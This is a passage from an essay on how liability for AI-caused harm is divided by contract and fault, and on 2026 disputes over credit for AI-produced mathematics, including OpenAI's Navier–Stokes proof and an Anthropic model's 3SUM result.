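Companies rarely leave the final division to a court. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and it can override the fault shares completely. If A's licence requires commercial users to indemnify it, and D accepted those terms, the patients can still collect from A, but A can then recover the full $1,000,000 from D, which would otherwise have paid $600,000. If D also became insolvent, the indemnity would be worthless and A would bear the entire loss.

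These contracts move money among the parties but usually don't bind victims, who never signed them. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract, but it can agree not to seek repayment from a micro or small company that supplied it with defective software. This lets start-ups sell components to large firms without risking bankruptcy, and the victim loses nothing as long as the large firm can pay.

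Contracts also fill gaps in regulation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for compliance after someone modifies a general-purpose model, and suggests ways for providers and licensees to address this in their agreements. For B, the most valuable term might be a right to A's test results. A warning that fine-tuning on narrow data weakens safety behaviour would make B's model safer, and would make it harder for B to claim ignorance later.

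How contracts divide liability depends a lot on bargaining power. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promise to defend many business customers against copyright claims over outputs, on conditions such as keeping the safety filters on. Standard terms usually offer much less protection against other kinds of loss, and often cap what the supplier owes. This is Nissenbaum's "ownership without liability", with an exception for the risk that worried large customers most. Small deployers can seldom negotiate better terms, and people who download an open model under a standard licence don't negotiate at all.

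### Why data providers rarely pay

Data providers are nearly always the plaintiffs in cases about training data. GEMA, Getty, Like Company and the authors who settled with Anthropic all wanted to be paid or to stop the use of their material. It is hard to find a case in which an injured person has tried to make a data provider pay for a model's output.

There are good reasons for this. Most providers never agreed to the use of their work and owe no duty of care to strangers who might rely on a model. Each contribution is usually tiny, and its effect is hard to prove. Product liability doesn't help much because information is not a product. Under the EU directive, a continuing supply of data that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, can count as a component, but a set of old records that a hospital hands over is harder to fit into that category.

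C could still be liable to B for breach of contract or misrepresentation if it had told B that the records included toxicity results when they didn't, since B would have relied on a false statement. Someone who deliberately poisoned the data would be liable for much the same reason as any other saboteur. Ordinarily, whoever chose to train on the data has the legal duty to check it, which seems right because that party can test the finished model.

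### Who should pay first?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a flaw in the base model, that is normally the developer. If a thorough safety test costs $200,000 and 50 companies build on A's model, A can run the test once, while the deployers would spend $10 million running it separately. A also has the weights and training data, can fix the flaw for everyone, and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. Victims are more likely to collect from a large developer than from a company like B.

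The case for holding deployers responsible is that many failures arise only when someone puts the model to use. A couldn't have tested D's system prompt because A had never seen it, while D could have tested it in an afternoon. D also knows who its customers are, can watch for complaints and can switch the service off. If A had to pay for all the injuries, D would have less reason to take these precautions and might keep the prompt that made the answers shorter.

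Making developers pay for all harm would also conflict with how the law treats credit. Patent law would probably give A's staff no rights to the compound, however much the base model contributed. If A had to cover the injuries from failed drugs but got nothing extra from successful ones, it might refuse to let anyone use its model for chemistry. A could charge more for the model to cover this risk, but developers that give their models away don't have that option.

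The strongest objection to relying on deployers is that many of them will be small. A company with $50,000 can lose little more than that to a million-dollar judgment, so the threat of liability won't make it careful enough. Joint and several liability partly addresses this by giving developers a reason to choose solvent customers and require them to have insurance. But when anyone can download a model, nobody can impose that requirement unless the law makes deployers get insurance before they offer the model for risky uses.

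Dividing the cost among the companies by fault is probably better than always making the developer pay or always making the deployer pay. A should pay for weaknesses it could have found before release, B for what its fine-tuning did to the warnings, and D for its prompt. The best reason to let the patients collect in full from any firm found liable is that they should not have to wait while the three firms argue over their shares. D is the most practical firm to approach first, because E dealt with it and it is the most likely to know which model gave the answer.

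## Disputed credit for AI-produced mathematics in 2026

During 2026 AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and some of the proofs led to public disputes over credit. These disputes are easier to follow than most because a computer can check a proof line by line, so both sides can agree that a result is correct while disputing who deserves credit for it.

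### Ten results and the papers behind them

Around 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, a model it was still developing. The write-up was nearly 250 pages long, and OpenAI said the results cost only $2,000 to generate. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists soon found that two of the most exciting results drew on recent work by other people.

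One result concerns how tightly equal balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller said OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research, and that the pattern looked systematic and pointed to misconduct.

The other result concerns groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and Astra proved that at least one group is an exception. The proof's key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. Thom called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at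 Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he faulted the company's publicity, which had said that there had been no progress on the main result in any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

OpenAI later corrected that wording. According to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, it also promised updates "consistent with standard academic practice".

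Mathematicians expect a citation whether Astra learned Miller's argument from the 2016 paper or worked it out independently, because priority goes to whoever published an idea first, and a later author is supposed to search for earlier work. Miller can therefore support his complaint by comparing the two arguments, and doesn't need training data attribution.

The people who published the paper were responsible for that search, since a model can't be held accountable for leaving out a citation. But at $200 per result, a proof probably costs less than a day of an expert's time, while finding out where its ideas came from can take several experts much longer than a day.

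### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, while its total energy stays finite. An AI model also translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

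The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution with a singularity. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. However, combining the layers made the outside force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions, so the remaining task was to keep the force smooth.

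Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year on this, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Buckmaster describes it as a personal collaboration. They succeeded for the Euler equations in August and were still making the model's proof readable when OpenAI began its own effort.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
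| 22 August | They have a Lean-checked proof for Euler with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking it in Lean and contacts the pair |
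| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, with a statement by Buckmaster about OpenAI's conduct |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

OpenAI used agents, which are copies of the model that work on their own and send one another messages. It assigned the four answers that the official problem allows, two of which include an outside force, to separate groups. It also gave agents easier problems, and about 100 of them solved a force-free version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*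 (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

### The offers of credit

The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* describes both and notes that no independent process has tested either account of the private conversations.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says he contacted Alpöge to coordinate their announcements because he believed that Alpöge and Buckmaster had also solved Navier–Stokes. His message said that an OpenAI model had found a proof "with very little human input", and offered the two of them all the academic accolades. He learned only on a call with Buckmaster that their result was about Euler. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company offered to let them publish first, suggest that they receive the prize, and make Buckmaster lead author of a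 rewritten version of OpenAI's proof.

Buckmaster turned the offers down. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He adds that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Bubeck has apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he made in response to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press and withdrew at once.

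The accounts agree that OpenAI was willing to have Buckmaster, but not Alpöge, as an author of the Navier–Stokes paper. The usual rules of authorship don't support this distinction. Neither man had knowingly contributed to OpenAI's proof, and rewriting it so that other mathematicians could follow it might have earned either man a place on the paper. OpenAI had an understandable reason to keep a rival's employee away from an unreleased system, but that doesn't affect who deserves credit for work they have done.

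The most generous offer, OpenAI's proposal that Buckmaster and Alpöge take every accolade for the Navier–Stokes proof, was questionable because accepting it would have publicly credited them with a result they hadn't reached. OpenAI thought they had reached it when it made the offer, but by Altman's account it later suggested that they should get the prize. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money itself.

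### Who conceived it?

US law doesn't allow patents on pure mathematics, but patent law's test of conception is still useful for asking who had the idea. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. If so, probably nobody at the company had the complete argument in mind before the agents produced it. The team would be in the same position as E, the chemist, when E names a target and the model returns a finished compound.

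Buckmaster says the claim of very little human input turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's account partly supports him, since its staff chose which problem to concentrate on and decided how ideas should move between groups, much like people directing a laboratory. OpenAI has a conflict of interest on this point, because a smaller human role makes its model look more impressive but weakens its staff's claim to the discovery.

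Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the strongest human claim to the central idea. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Patent law would still give them no credit, because a strategy is not a complete proof and they did not collaborate with OpenAI as Freeman and Wood had with Honjo. Citation is a better way to credit them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work and that of Fan Zheng, and that its strategy is closely related to theirs.

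Buckmaster and Alpöge have a stronger claim to the Euler result than the OpenAI team has to the Navier–Stokes proof, even though models wrote both proofs. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. But the two had picked an unusual strategy, pursued it for most of a year, and understood the subject well enough to judge the models' output.

CRediT's contributor roles would describe the work on Navier–Stokes more fully than a test of who had the idea:

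| Role | Who might have it |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Staff who chose the problem; the mathematical strategy came from outside the team |
| Methodology and Software | Staff who designed and built the system of agents |
| Formal analysis | Staff who ran the agents |
| Validation | Staff who used Astra to produce and check the Lean version |
| Supervision | Staff who moved agents and ideas between groups |
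| Resources | Staff who provided the computing |

Most of these people did necessary work, but the table has no row for inventing the argument. Under CRediT, that would count as Formal analysis and be credited to whoever ran the model. The European Mathematical Society describes the paper as authored by OpenAI. A company's name is even less informative, because a reader with a question about page 90 would not know which person should answer it.

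### Could the drafts have trained the model?

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them, and says he got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster says he has no evidence that this happened (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*).

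There has been little news on this since. In late October 2026, the Oxford mathematician András Juhász wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* that OpenAI had officially denied that the pair's conversations were in its training data. That denial would go further than the September announcement, but outsiders can't check either statement.

OpenAI could start checking without an attribution method by looking up whether Buckmaster and Alpöge used personal accounts, which it trains on by default, or business accounts. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that it is unclear which terms covered Buckmaster's account. If the terms for both accounts excluded their sessions from training, that would answer the question about training.

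If the terms allowed training, the timing would still make a large effect less likely. OpenAI began training the new model only 13 days after the breakthrough, so the latest drafts would have had to enter the training data very quickly. Older drafts had more time but contained less of the final argument. A large effect is still possible because OpenAI switched to a further trained version of the model during the effort, and the new model may have been built on an earlier one that had trained on older sessions.

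Measuring the effect properly would mean retraining the model without the drafts and comparing the results. One success can't show how likely success was, so OpenAI would have to repeat the search many times. If each attempt cost $5 million, 20 attempts with the drafts and 20 without would cost $200 million, before counting the retraining. In a cheaper experiment, OpenAI could give each model the bare problem 1,000 times, stop each attempt much earlier, and count how often the model tried the layered construction with an outside force. If the model trained on the drafts did so 30 times and the other did so 10 times, the drafts would have made the model more likely to start with the right approach, but nobody would know how much that had helped it to finish.

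Only OpenAI could do this, and it might struggle to find the drafts if names were removed from the sessions. Removing the drafts alone might also change nothing, because the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa contain much of the same strategy and the model might have learned it from them. The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, so they might have found those papers there even if the papers were not in the training data. The agents' logs might show whether they did, and TNW lists the release of those logs among the facts that could settle the matter.

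OpenAI argues that its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that its Euler result is a different statement because it involves no outside force. Such differences are good evidence that the model did not copy the pair's proof, but weaker evidence against influence, because a draft could still have steered the model toward a promising approach. eChai Ventures cites a report that Bubeck accepted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's. That similarity doesn't show that the model learned from the drafts, because both teams built on the same published strategy and OpenAI had assigned some agents to the versions with an outside force from the start.

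The case shows that the default terms are awkward for researchers. A scientist can pay for a tool, use it to develop an unpublished idea, and thereby help train a model that its owner then uses on the same problem. Researchers can opt out in a few minutes, but those who don't may be unable to prove later that their work influenced the result.

### The rumour

OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work also influenced it in another way. Altman wrote that the company tried Navier–Stokes because it had heard rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and wanted to see whether its own could too. OpenAI later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved only a related problem. Without the rumours, OpenAI might not have tried Navier–Stokes that week.

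A rumour like this is valuable, even if it contains no mathematics, because it can raise a company's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose a company thinks a famous proof would be worth $20 million in publicity and that looking for it would cost $4 million. If it sees a 10 percent chance of success, the attempt would return $2 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the company hears that another team's model has just succeeded, it might raise its estimate to 50 percent, and the average return would rise to $10 million.

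No method of data attribution would detect this influence, because it worked through the OpenAI staff who decided what to ask the model, not through the training data. Retraining the model without the drafts and giving it the same problem wouldn't reveal the influence either, because the rumour was the reason for posing that problem in the first place. The evidence for this kind of influence consists of messages, dates and what people admit.

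Knowing that a problem is probably solvable may not deserve credit, because it is far from knowing the solution, and mathematicians don't usually become co-authors for encouraging someone else to try a problem. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for Euler with a smooth force and claims Navier–Stokes for itself, which seems fair if the drafts played no part. Juhász thinks people should separate competition from proper attribution and from the handling of ideas shared in confidence. He says that scooping is more common among mathematicians than they like to admit, but he doesn't excuse OpenAI's alleged failures.

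But speed makes the competition harsher. Ten years ago, a mathematician who heard such a rumour would usually have needed months or years to act on it, which gave the discoverers time to write their paper properly, whereas OpenAI needed less than a week. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to polish their proofs but published early, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post named after OpenAI's announcement, compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. If mathematics has become like that, researchers have a strong reason to stop telling colleagues what they are working on.

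### Two authors for an Anthropic model's proof

The third arrangement is much simpler. On 5 October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams released *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had widely assumed that no algorithm could solve these problems in substantially fewer than n² and n³ steps respectively, where n is the number of items or points, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. The paper refutes both assumptions by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

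An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. The paper's authors are Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened the proof, as Vassilevska Williams explained in an October note on the write-up.

The two named experts have a good claim to authorship, because improving a proof is a substantial contribution and they can answer questions about the result. The note makes clear that they didn't conceive the original argument. This is a sensible way to divide credit, since readers know where the proof came from and who is accountable for it. As usual, the list of authors leaves out the people who built the model and those whose papers it was trained on.

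OpenAI had offered Buckmaster a similar arrangement when it proposed that he lead a rewrite of its Navier–Stokes proof. The problem was the offer's terms and timing, rather than the arrangement itself. The offer excluded his collaborator, and it came while he was trying to find out whether OpenAI's model had learned from his drafts.

### What mathematicians want to reward

Mathematicians had begun to organise before these disputes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared on 2 June. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI carefully and to affirm that authorship is human.

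The Navier–Stokes announcement made the argument much more heated. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, released a letter, which Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value them mainly as a way to reach understanding. They say companies often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work, and that this raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism. The letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

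Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

The letter also contains an argument about who deserves credit. The medallists say that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. If understanding is the goal, the people who explain a proof may deserve as much credit as the person or AI that found it. By that standard, Alman and Vassilevska Williams would deserve a great deal of credit.

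In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He is closer to the first group and doesn't want the profession to call its attitude wrong. His point matters for credit because a community that mainly wants to solve problems would find it hard to explain why the solver should suddenly matter less. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

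Juhász makes this objection more strongly. Solving a famous old problem used to be the pinnacle of a mathematician's career, and he observes that people began to call such problems mere proxies for understanding once AI could solve them. That is a little unfair to the medallists, since Gowers described the same disagreement about 25 years ago, but journals and prizes have mostly rewarded solutions. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, accepts the letter's complaint about rushed announcements and poor citation, but doubts that the profession has nurtured students and ideas as carefully as the medallists suggest.

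Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends AI's contributions in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that standards of understanding and proof have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen doesn't think it is necessarily a fault that interpreting an AI system's output may take a community.

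The best reason to credit a model openly is accuracy. If Alman and Vassilevska Williams hadn't mentioned Anthropic's model, readers would have credited them with an argument they didn't find. The best reason for caution is that praise for a model can hide the people whose ideas it used, as Miller and Fournier-Facio complained in August. Such praise also advertises the developer. A paper can state exactly what the model did and cite the people whose ideas it used without listing the model as an author.

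The European Mathematical Society also raised the concern that OpenAI's model was not generally available. This affects credit as well as fairness, because outsiders can't test how much of the result depended on the model, the prompts or the number of agents.

Theoretical computer scientists have gone furthest in changing their rules. STOC, one of their leading conferences, adopted an experimental policy for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but an author of each paper must explain the work in a video. The committee also limits each author to five submissions and makes all submissions public, with the authors' names.

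The video tests understanding, so it should catch people who submit a model's proof without understanding it. It can't show who had the idea, because someone who has studied a model's proof thoroughly could explain it as well as someone who invented it. That may be deliberate, since the committee allows AI and wants somebody who can answer for the result. Only one author has to give the explanation, so a co-author who understands very little could still share the credit.

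In November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, showed 1,665 papers, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. With so many papers, hiring committees can't treat a long publication list as proof of ability. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty under which committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.
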